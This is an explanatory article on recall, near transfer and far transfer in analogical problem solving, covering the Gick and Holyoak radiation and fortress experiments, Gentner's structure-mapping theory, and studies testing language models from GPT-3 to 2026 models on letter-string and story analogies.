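# Recall, near transfer and far transfer in tests of AI capability

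## Solving a new problem with a known case: background

A person or an AI language model can answer a hard question by recalling an answer learned earlier, adapting the solution to a similar problem, or applying a solution from a distant field. Psychologists call the use of an old solution on a new problem transfer, which is near or far depending on how similar the two problems are. The difference between recall, near transfer and far transfer matters for tests of AI because a test score is based only on the number of correct answers, not on how the model reached them.

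Much of the psychology goes back to one puzzle, the radiation problem. The German psychologist Karl Duncker included it in his work on productive thinking, which appeared in 1935 and in English in 1945. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, put it to students roughly as follows. A doctor has a patient with a malignant stomach tumor. The doctor cannot operate, and the patient will die unless the tumor is destroyed. A certain kind of ray can destroy it if enough of the radiation reaches the tumor at once. But rays that strong also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumor. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumor and spare the healthy tissue?

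Gick and Holyoak paired the problem with a story about a war. A dictator rules a small country from a fortress at its center, surrounded by farms and villages, with many roads leading out. A general raises an army at the border that could take the fortress if it attacked all at once. Then a spy reports that the dictator has mined every road. Small groups can cross the mines safely, because the dictator still has to move troops and workers in and out, but a large force would set them off. The blast would wreck the road, and the dictator would destroy many villages in revenge. So the general splits the army into small groups and sends each one to the start of a different road. On a signal they all advance, get past the mines, and attack the fortress together at full strength.

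The general's plan also solves the doctor's problem. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that each patch of healthy tissue receives one weak ray while the tumor receives all of them. Psychologists came to call this the convergence solution. It is close to real medical practice. Gick and Holyoak note that standard radiotherapy turns the ray source around the patient and keeps the tumor at the focus, although the dose then builds up over time instead of all at once.

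### Base case and target problem

The fortress story serves as the base case, a known problem with its solution, from which something carries over. (Many psychologists write "source" for "base".) The radiation problem is the target problem, the new one that somebody has to solve. The two line up part by part:

| Part | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take the fortress | Destroy the tumor |
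| Means | An army | Rays |
| Full force along one path | Sets off the mines and costs villages | Kills healthy tissue |
| Weak force along one path | Crosses safely, too small to win | Spares the tissue, too weak to work |
| Solution | Small groups on many roads, arriving together | Weak rays from many sides, meeting at the tumor |

The columns share a pattern of causes and obstacles, even though an army does not look like a ray and a village has little in common with the lining of a stomach. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, defines analogy as one system of relations that holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

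Surface similarity is likeness in objects, wording or setting. Structural similarity is likeness in the relations between the parts, especially in what causes or prevents what. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, distinguish the two by asking whether a feature makes a causal difference to reaching the goal. A fortress is made of stone and a tumor of cells, but that is a surface difference because the general's plan needs only a target in the middle of something fragile. If the hospital had only one ray machine, the difference would be structural, because the doctor could no longer copy the plan without changing it.

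The same plan can turn up in other settings. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a story in which a fire chief has a ring of firefighters throw their buckets of water at a blaze at the same time. The story would also serve as a base case for the radiation problem, though it has no army, roads or mines.

### Retrieving, mapping, adapting and checking

Researchers differ in how they break down people's use of analogy. Gentner lists retrieval, mapping and evaluation, while Holyoak and Koh treat building the new solution as a separate step. Together they give four operations, which can overlap and need not happen in a fixed order.

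Retrieval means bringing a base case to mind when facing a target problem. Somebody who read the fortress story last week has to think of it while reading about a tumor, even though the medical text doesn't mention soldiers or roads.

Mapping means matching the parts of the two cases, as the table does. In Gick and Holyoak's account, the solver may begin by noticing that both cases have something in the middle of something else, and so pair the fortress with the tumor. After making a few such pairs, the solver expects the other parts to match by role, and pairs the general with the doctor and the army with the rays.

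The mapped solution usually needs adapting. A general can order an army to divide, but a doctor can't split a ray that way and has to use several machines that each emit a weak one. The story also includes many roads, whereas the medical problem has no mention of paths, so the solver has to work out that rays can enter a body from any side. For a hospital with only one machine, Holyoak and Koh suggest passing its beam through a device that spreads the rays out, then bringing them back to a focus at the tumor.

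The solver then has to check the analogy, because it does not guarantee a correct answer. According to Gentner, the pairing of parts must be consistent, the conclusions must not contradict what the solver already knows about the target, and if there is a goal, the conclusions should serve it. Gick and Holyoak wrote another ending to the fortress story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines and the army crawls through. It shows how a good mapping can still lead to a bad answer. The equivalent for the patient is cutting a path to the tumor or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, but the problem rules out operating.

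### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A human solver has the base case either in memory or on a page in front of them. The nearest counterparts for a language model are its weights and its prompt.

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well, and then they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain why the weights are not a database. Even the people who build a model generally cannot point to the numbers that hold a particular document. The weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. After "Harry", the token "Potter" may get a high probability and "Truman" a lower one. A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats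 the step. The choice often involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

Sometimes a model learns a passage so closely that it puts most of the probability on the exact continuation, or on something very close to it. Machine-learning researchers call this memorization. Models also retain general patterns from many texts without the exact wording. In a test of transfer, a model may therefore have stored a worked solution nearly word for word, or only the general shape of many such solutions.

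The prompt is the text that a user or a piece of software supplies when the model is in use. Reading it does not change the model's weights. The model turns the text into temporary internal states and uses them while it answers. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these states "activation memory" and knowledge in the weights "parametric memory". *Context windows*, a technical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the text available to a model during an answer to a "working memory". According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

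*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can use information in the prompt more flexibly than the same information learned into the weights. In its simplest example, a model that learned in training that Plato taught Aristotle may be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. If the same fact is in its prompt, the model can readily answer the second question.

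If a tester prints the fortress story above the radiation problem, the base case is already in the prompt, and the model only has to identify it as relevant and apply it. If the problem appears alone, the model must also retrieve the base case from its training. Engineers mostly use "retrieval" for software that searches a collection of documents and pastes the results into the prompt. In the psychologists' sense, retrieval also covers a model drawing on a case from its weights, which contain no file to look up.

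### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The tester sets questions or tasks, scores the results and compares them with a standard, such as the performance of human experts. Many evaluations cover ordinary skills like programming. Others test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or a cyberattack. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends capability evaluations as one practice for managing risk.

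A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer or a law, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A February 2026 press release on the same report, carried by the news agency AAP, lists such thresholds next to "if-then" safety commitments. In these commitments, the "if" is a model reaching the threshold, and the "then" might be tighter security or limits on who may use the model.

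Thresholds concern what people could do with a model after its release, on problems that aren't in any test. A developer therefore has to use test results to infer how the model would do on those problems. The reliability of that inference depends on how the model reached its correct answers.

### One answer, three routes

A puzzle by Holyoak and Koh makes a harmless test question. A physics lab owns an expensive light bulb. Someone left it on overnight, it overheated, and the filament broke in two. The glass is sealed, so nobody can reach inside. A strong laser beam would fuse the filament but also break the glass, while a weak beam would do nothing to either. How can the lab repair the bulb? The answer is to place several lasers in a circle around the bulb and aim weak beams at the filament all at once.

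Three models could all give this answer and differ only in their training data. One was trained on the puzzle and its solution, and it reproduces the solution in the same or nearly the same words, which is called verbatim recall.

Another model has seen only a variant, also written by Holyoak and Koh, in which the lab uses ultrasound to jar apart two fused wires in the filament. The model replaces the ultrasound with lasers and keeps the rest of the plan. This is near transfer, which means solving a variant of a known case within the same field. Even a swap this small needs a check, because a model that replaced lasers with ultrasound would map every part correctly and still propose a repair that fails. Holyoak and Koh concede that ultrasound cannot cross the vacuum inside a bulb.

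The remaining model's training data contain only the fortress story, and nothing about bulbs or beams. This model has to treat the filament as the fortress and the fragile glass as the mined roads with the villages behind them. Far transfer means using a base case from another field that has the same structure but few of the same surface details. The boundary between near and far transfer is less sharp than these examples suggest. The radiation problem would fall somewhere in between as a base case for the bulb, because it comes from medicine but X-rays are much more like lasers than an army is.

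All three models earn the same mark, but a tester should expect different things of them on the next problem. If the lab has only one laser, a model that recites the stored answer will propose a circle of lasers that the lab does not own, whereas a model that can adapt the plan might find a way to spread and refocus the beam. The next problem might instead come from a waterworks that must fill a tank in the middle of town within the hour, where any single pipe into the tank would burst at the flow this requires. The solution is to send a modest flow through all the pipes at once. Recalling the answer to the bulb problem gives no reason to expect that a model will solve the pipe problem. Near transfer gives little more, unless the training data happen to include a solved case about water supply. Solving the bulb problem by adapting the fortress solution does give some reason, though one success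 is weak evidence of a general ability.

Testers have less control over a real model's training data. Gentner reports a dispute over whether language models reason by analogy at all, and a key question is whether they simply found the answers in their training data. Evaluators use the term "contamination" when training data contains test items or their equivalents. The bulb puzzle is a likely case, because the appendix to Holyoak and Koh's 1987 article gives the laser and ultrasound versions with their solutions. A large model has probably trained on that text and on the fortress story, so it could have reached the right answer by any of the three routes.

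## Mapping: matching the structure of two cases

When the base case is already given, the solver mainly has to map it onto the new case. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how people do this. Since 2022, researchers have also debated whether language models can do it, mainly using puzzles made of short strings of letters.

### Attributes, relations and connected systems

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out the theory that most later accounts build on. The paper begins by showing why counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would work just as well with a square battery. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

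Gentner therefore separates the objects in a case from the statements a person can make about them. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A first-order relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects whole statements. "The sun's pull causes the planet to revolve" is a higher-order relation, because the cause links two relations instead of two things:

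CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND (planet, sun)]

To map the solar system onto a hydrogen atom, people match the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet. They drop attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and try to keep relations. But they keep the relation "more massive than" and drop "hotter than", although both compare the sun with a planet in the same way.

Gentner explains this by a preference for connected systems of relations, which she calls systematicity. Mass belongs to such a system. For two bodies a distance R apart, with masses m₁ and m₂ and accelerations a₁ and a₂, the force F between them is

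F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

where G is the gravitational constant. Both bodies feel the same force, so the lighter one accelerates more and does the orbiting. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to circle the planet. The atom obeys an equation of the same form, with electric charges instead of masses in the force term. Temperature has no place in either equation, so "hotter than" has nothing to hold it in the mapping.

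The same preference favors causes. Suppose a teacher explains why a warm house cools in winter by saying that heat is like water. A pupil may know that a vessel of water has a lid on top and that water flows out if the vessel has a hole. Both facts would map onto the house, but the leak is more useful because it links the hole to the loss of water as cause and effect, while the lid is only a fact about position.

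The pairing also has to be one-to-one. If the sun stands for the nucleus, it cannot also stand for the electron. When two relations match, the things that fill the same role in each must match too, so "the planet revolves around the sun" cannot line up with "the nucleus revolves around the electron". Gentner lists both constraints among the hallmarks of mapping in the 2025 encyclopedia article.

The theory can also be used to place near and far transfer on one scale. Another star system with planets shares both relations and attributes with ours, which Gentner calls literal similarity. An atom shares relations with our solar system but almost no attributes, so that comparison is an analogy. A sunflower resembles the sun only in appearance. Literal similarity gradually becomes analogy as two cases share fewer attributes, so the theory gives no reason to expect a sharp line between near and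 far transfer.

Holyoak proposed a different account in 1985, in which an analogy is a similarity with respect to a goal and the solver's goal guides the mapping. The two accounts disagree most about comparisons made without a goal, such as comparing the atom to the solar system. They disagree less about a case like the doctor who wants to destroy a tumor, because the relations that matter to the goal are usually also the ones that form a causal system.

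### The structure-mapping engine

In 1989 Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner published the structure-mapping engine, a computer program that implements the theory. A person first writes out each case as a list of objects, attributes and relations. The program then works in four steps.

1. It makes local matches. It pairs each relation in the base case with every relation of the same name in the target problem, and then pairs their parts. At this stage the pairs may contradict each other. For analogies, the program ignores attributes unless they sit inside a matching higher-order relation.
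2. It scores each match. With the default values, two relations earn 0.5 for having the same name, 0.3 for being of the same order and 0.4 if their parts could match. The program combines these so that the total never exceeds 1, which gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.79. Each match then passes 80% of its score down to its parts.
3. It merges the local matches into the largest groups it can build without giving any object two partners. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores.
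4. It carries inferences over. If the base case contains something that is connected to the winning group and missing from the target problem, the program copies it across and swaps in the matching objects.

The second step expresses systematicity as a score. An isolated first-order relation scores 0.79. If the same relation is part of a matching cause that also scores 0.79, it receives a further 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632, and its total rises to 1 − (0.21 × 0.368), or about 0.92. Connected relations therefore score higher than isolated ones, even though the program contains no information about orbits or leaks.

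### Where the general and the doctor part ways

Gick and Holyoak broke the fortress story and the radiation problem into numbered statements and matched the statements across the two. The table shows a simplified version of those statements in the form the engine needs.

| Relation | Fortress story | Radiation problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCATED-IN | fortress, country | tumor, body | Pairs fortress with tumor, country with body |
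| WANTS-TO-OVERCOME | general, fortress | doctor, tumor | Pairs general with doctor |
| CAN-OVERCOME | whole army, fortress | strong rays, tumor | Pairs army with rays |
| TOO-WEAK-FOR | small group, fortress | weak ray, tumor | Pairs small group with weak ray |
| DESTROYS | mines, army | rays, healthy tissue | Clash: pairs mines with rays, army with tissue |
| DIVIDES | general, army | missing | Inference: the doctor divides the rays |
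| CONVERGE-ON | small groups, fortress | missing | Inference: weak rays converge on the tumor |

The analogy fails at the fifth row. In the story, the mines would destroy the army, but in the hospital, the rays would destroy the healthy tissue. The army cannot be matched with both the rays and the tissue, so the engine keeps the group with more matches, which pairs the army with the rays, and drops the DESTROYS row. The engine still reaches the right solution, but it loses the explanation of why a direct attack will not work.

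The mismatch disappears when both cases are described more generally, as ones where a full-strength attack along one path is impossible. The army and the rays then play the same role again. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of description for solving a problem is the one where the most parts correspond. Extra detail adds mismatches like this one, but a description that is too general leaves out correspondences the solver needs.

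The main objection to the engine also concerns how the cases are described. The engine matches only relations with identical names. The story is about capturing a fortress and the problem is about destroying a tumor, so a person had to notice that both are ways of overcoming something and use the same word in both descriptions. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that this preparation requires most of the intelligence and that the program does only the easy part. Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues published a rebuttal in 1998. The same disagreement about where mapping begins recurs in the dispute over language models, which receive plain text and have to find the relations themselves.

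### People and GPT-3 with the story on the page

In their first experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave ten students the fortress story, told them to try using it as a hint, and let them reread it while they worked on the radiation problem. All ten proposed the convergence solution, compared with none of the ten students who had no story. The experimenters reminded anyone who got stuck to use the story, so the result shows that people can make this mapping but is weaker evidence of how easy they find it.

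People also mapped solutions that the problem forbids. Eight of the ten students who read the tunnel version proposed operating, compared with 43% of the others. In another version, the general finds one road without mines, and seven of its ten readers thought of sending the rays down an open passage, usually the esophagus.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on the same pair. Given the radiation problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumor. When the fortress story came before the problem, it gave the convergence solution, and when asked, it could match the general with the doctor, the dictator with the tumor and the army with the rays. With two irrelevant stories added, GPT-3 proposed the injection again. It returned to the convergence solution when prompted to consider the earlier stories.

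This was a small, informal trial on a famous puzzle that GPT-3 had very likely seen in training. But training alone does not explain the result, because GPT-3 gave the famous answer only when the prompt included the story, which is the effect a correct mapping would have.

### The letter-string dispute

For systematic tests, most researchers have used a type of puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter invented to study analogy with as little background knowledge as possible. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see that the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. The first pair of strings is the base case, and the new string is the target problem. A tester can make the mapping harder by reversing the new string, doubling its letters or replacing them with numbers.

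Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall than the average student. It also beat the average of 40 students on puzzles the researchers had designed from scratch. In these, the solver works out the rule behind a three-by-three grid of digits and fills in the last cell. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being directly trained for it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the reported effects on the digit grids with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are public.

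One concern was that the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that the comparison with students could not establish a general ability. They gave GPT-3 puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, and it did much worse than people on all but one type.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and more than 250 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols, and showed the new order with every puzzle. For example, if b and u trade places, a u c d changes to a u c e. The rule is the same, so someone who understands it should do about as well as with the normal alphabet.

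On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabets grew stranger, while the human score stayed roughly level. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles because both people and models did badly. With three complications at once, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

In the digit grids, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, although the symbol grids must have looked just as unfamiliar. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%.

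#### Was the fault counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered another explanation. A puzzle with a scrambled alphabet requires working out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that time were bad at counting along lists. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the scrambled puzzles. A version that could write and run code reached about the human level, but solved only 22.5% when told not to use code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but less than code did.

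An earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), gives an example in which the scrambled alphabet starts x y l k w b f z t. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code to number the letters, found that m comes two places after v, and moved f two places along to get k w b t. Nobody had told it to do this or mentioned that the distance mattered. The researchers also tried a second scrambled alphabet, in case the first was in the training data, and GPT-4's results hardly changed. Human-level performance on these puzzles is not very high, since GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 wrong in this version of the study.

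Lewis and Mitchell reject the explanation. They argue that solving such a puzzle requires only an understanding of what "next" and "previous" mean in the order on the page, which is what they wanted to test. The solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They had also checked this understanding directly by asking GPT-4 for the letter after a given letter in a scrambled alphabet, and it was right every time.

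Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet when asked, yet fail to see that m comes two places after v. An analogy puzzle requires the second skill because solvers must work out the rule themselves. Webb and colleagues treat finding the distance as a preliminary step that supplies the input to analogical reasoning, while Lewis and Mitchell treat grasping an unfamiliar order as part of the reasoning. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, which is close to the old argument about who writes the descriptions for the structure-mapping engine.

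Another objection to the use of code is that GPT-4 succeeded only by turning an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people do the same, and that the purpose of analogy is to understand an unfamiliar problem through a familiar one.

#### Children, adults and symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, added children to the comparison. They gave very simple letter-string analogies to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024, first in the Latin alphabet, then in Greek letters, then in an invented list of symbols beginning with * and @. They showed the order of the letters or symbols each time.

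| Share correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children started below three of the four models and finished above all of them. Stevenson and colleagues call the Greek letters near transfer and the symbols far transfer. The drop is more striking because both are near compared with the step from a fortress to a tumor. The kind of puzzle stays the same and only the characters change.

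In follow-up tests, the models could apply a rule such as "repeat the last letter" in any alphabet, but they had trouble with symbols when the rule depended on the order of the list, especially when it went backwards or skipped a place. This fits the view of Webb and colleagues that the models were failing at one operation, not at mapping as a whole. But Claude-3.5's score on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%, even though it could name the neighbors of a symbol about as well as those of a Latin letter when asked directly. The models also copied the change literally in 5% to 21% of their answers, which no adult or child did. For instance, they put a c at the end of a string because the example ended in c.

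Stevenson and colleagues link the difficulty with order to research on models' internal states. A 2025 study by Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson found that the internal representation of a concept such as "antonym" stayed much the same across tasks, but those of "previous" and "next" did not. A model without a general representation of "next" would have to rely on what it has learned about particular lists, which would help little with an invented list. Webb and colleagues cite other studies of internal mechanisms to support their view that models contain structured representations of relations. Neither side has yet connected a mechanism to models' successes and failures on these puzzles.

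Stevenson and colleagues probably lowered the models' scores by limiting each answer to ten tokens. The models could not work through a problem in writing before they replied, while the children could take their time.

#### The newest models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* came out in 2026, but its models date from 2024. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled alphabet, with 1,200 puzzles for each model. The relevant letters were one place apart in half of the puzzles and two places apart in the other half.

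OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, solved 99.17% of the one-step puzzles and 97.33% of the two-step ones. Kimi-K3 scored 90.50% and 85.33%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 80.67% and 76.00%, and Qwen3.8-27B 64.33% and 62.67%. GLM-5.3 scored 58.67% on the one-step puzzles but only 29.50% on the two-step ones. People scored 51.5% on the two-step puzzles in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models scored higher than that, and GLM-5.3 scored well below it.

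GPT-3, GPT-4 and the models of 2024 did much worse than people once the alphabet changed, but these results show that GPT-5.4 does not. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review from May, still reported that people did better than any of the language models on such puzzles, which is not true of GPT-5.4. The results also make the counting explanation more plausible. If GPT-4 had lacked any ability to map, it is hard to see why a calculator for letter positions would have helped so much, or why later models would have closed the gap completely.

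However, Long and colleagues used a single alphabet that had been public for more than two years, so a 2026 model may have trained on the puzzles. They did not check for this with a new alphabet, as Webb and colleagues had done for GPT-4, and they did not test lists of symbols, where the models of 2024 did worst. The scores are also still uneven across the six tasks, and an average can hide a task that a model almost never gets right. Four of the models did poorly at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter or sorting a jumbled one. At two steps, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the sequences, even though it solved most of the other puzzles.

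The amount of reasoning also affected accuracy. GPT-5.4 solved 89.33% of the one-step puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, ten percentage points less than at its highest. The other four models ran only at their default settings, so differences in reasoning may explain some of the gap between them and GPT-5.4.

### Stories with the same events and different causes

Letter strings have little of the causal structure that makes the fortress story useful, so researchers use stories that Gentner and colleagues wrote for experiments with people. In one example, a mule called Julius sees some pears that look rotten and wants a few to check whether he is right, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl called Cindy in a record shop. In the first, Cindy thinks the records look bad, wants to buy them to check, can't afford them and is disappointed.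 In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, gets over it and then decides that they were probably boring anyway. The two stories contain nearly the same events, but only the first has the same causes as the mule's story.

On pairs like this one, where the characters and objects differ, GPT-3 did not reliably choose the right story more often than chance, and the students clearly beat it. GPT-4 did better. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, GPT-4 was right in 31 of 36 trials (86%), compared with 78% for people. But its accuracy depended on the order of the choices, which made no difference to people. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 of 18 when it came second.

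Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often followed the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it without thinking about causes. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's score fell to 72% and people's fell to 70%. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4's score had really fallen further. The drop in people's scores does show that people had also been getting some help from the surface similarity.

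Models have done worse on larger collections of stories. Lewis and Mitchell describe a set of more than 1,000 problems on which people were much more accurate than every model tested, especially when the stories came from different settings. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* reports that models also had difficulty identifying and writing analogous stories in tests based on a collection of 24,000 pairs. These results may no longer describe the best models, given the reversal on letter strings.

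### Side demands that hide an ability

Almost every task requires some skill besides the one the tester wants to measure. Webb and colleagues compare the problem to testing young children or animals, who may fail because they did not follow the instructions or could not hold the tool. In the scrambled alphabets, the extra skill was counting. Another test required knowledge of how objects behave. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a problem from a study of children, who had to move gumballs into a bowl out of reach using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. The base case was a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles. GPT-3 correctly matched all the main parts of the two cases but then proposed elaborate solutions that could not have worked.

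GPT-3 could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem when asked for the pairs separately, which a tester who scored only the solution would have missed. Separating the skills also works for other tasks, and the letter-string studies show several ways to do it. Lewis and Mitchell tested the side skill alone by asking for the next letter. Webb and colleagues supplied the missing skill with a code tool and then took the tool away. The second test is stronger because it shows whether the skill made the difference, since a model can pass the separate check and still fail when it has to use both skills at once, as Claude-3.5 did with the symbols.

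Someone can always blame a failure on a side demand of the task, so this explanation should count only if removing the demand improves the result. GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the digit grids in which Lewis and Mitchell had moved the empty cell. Trouble finding the cell does not explain this, because GPT-4 gave the correct position in all nine trials when they asked where it was.

How much help to give also depends on what the tester wants to know. It makes sense to remove the need to count when testing whether a model can map at all. If the tester wants to know what a person could do with the model, the test should provide the tools that person would have. GPT-4's 21.7% then applies to someone without a code tool, and the human-level score to someone with one.

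## Retrieval: calling the right case to mind

Most of the mapping experiments gave the solver the base case. In ordinary life nobody supplies it, so a doctor whose patient can't be operated on would have to think of the fortress story unprompted. Experiments since 1980 show that people often fail to think of a useful case even when they remember it well. Language models also fail to use things they have learned, though partly for different reasons.

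### A story that people remember but do not use

Gick and Holyoak included the fortress story in a task presented as a memory test. Students had three minutes to study each of three stories, and wrote each one down from memory after studying it. The fortress story came between one about wine merchants and one about identical twins, neither of which helps with the radiation problem. After a short break, the students received the radiation problem as if it were a separate task. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, but did not tell the other 15.

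Of the 12 students given the hint, 11 found the convergence solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who were not given it. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories. Gick and Holyoak think it likely that only one student noticed the analogy unprompted. In an earlier experiment, 8% of students solved the problem without reading a story, so the fortress story was of little use until students were told it might help.

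Poor memory does not explain the difference. Gick and Holyoak split the story into 43 statements and counted how many each student had written down. The group with the hint averaged 32.1 and the group without it 33.5. The hint did not reveal which story to use or how, but it narrowed the search to three stories, which a student could try one after another. Nobody can search everything they know that way, so the high success rate with the hint does not show that people search their memories well once they decide to look for an analogy.

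The next experiment left out the other two stories. Of the students who read the fortress story before seeing the problem, 41% solved it without a hint. Another group worked on the problem for ten minutes before reading the story. Having the problem in mind did not seem to help them, since 10% found the solution before reading the story and 35% found it just after. Across both groups, 43% had the solution before the hint and 76% had it after.

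Gick and Holyoak suggest that a memory test draws students' attention to the exact wording, so they store a story about mines and villages instead of a plan for splitting a force and bringing it together. They compare this to a student who learns something in one class and fails to see that it applies to a problem in another. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) give a similar example from science in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. Someone who stores the solar system as bodies held together by gravity may find it harder to think of an atom than someone who stores it as a system with a central force.

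If the way people store a case affects whether they recall it later, studying it differently should help. Gick and Holyoak tested this in 1983 by giving people two convergence stories with different settings and asking what the stories had in common. These people were more likely to solve the radiation problem without a hint than people who had read only one such story. Those who described the shared principle best were the most successful. Comparing the stories draws attention to the plan they share and away from the details of either setting.

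### Which stories come to mind

The radiation experiments used one problem and a few stories. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used 18 to 20 sets of stories to find out what kind of similarity brings an old case to mind. In one story, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, with crude, featherless arrows and misses. Karla realizes that he wants her feathers, so she flies down and offers him a few. The hunter is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

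A week after reading the original stories, participants read new ones and wrote down any original that came to mind. Each participant saw only one new version of each story. Karla's story had four:

- An eagle survives an attack by a sportsman, gives him some tail feathers, and he promises never to attack eagles again.
- An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for such a promise. He later shoots her, and as she falls she sees her own feathers on the bolt.
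- A country that makes the world's smartest computers survives a missile attack by its neighbor. It offers to sell the neighbor some computers, and the neighbor promises never to attack again.
- The country sells its neighbor a computer in return for such a promise. The neighbor later conquers it with missiles guided by the country's own computers.

All four contain roughly the same events as the original. The eagle stories also have similar characters and objects, while the stories with a peaceful ending have the same causes. In the first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled 78% of the originals when given surface matches, such as the story of the eagle who dies, and 44% when given analogies, such as the peaceful computer story. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other. They gave the analogies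 4.40 and the surface matches 2.80, so the stories they recalled most easily were ones they considered poor guides.

The second experiment, with students at the University of Illinois, used all four versions. Separate groups of students rated the soundness.

| New story | Similar characters and objects | Same causes | Originals recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, peaceful ending | Yes | Yes | 56% | 4.41 |
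| Eagle, fatal ending | Yes | No | 53% | 2.70 |
| Country, peaceful ending | No | Yes | 12% | 4.16 |
| Country, fatal ending | No | No | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, whether or not the causes matched. Matching causes raised it by only three points, which was not statistically significant. Soundness, however, depended almost entirely on whether the causes matched, not on the characters. The recall rate for analogies fell from 44% in the first experiment to 12% in the second, so the exact rates depend heavily on the participants and materials. In both experiments, though, participants recalled surface matches more often than analogies.

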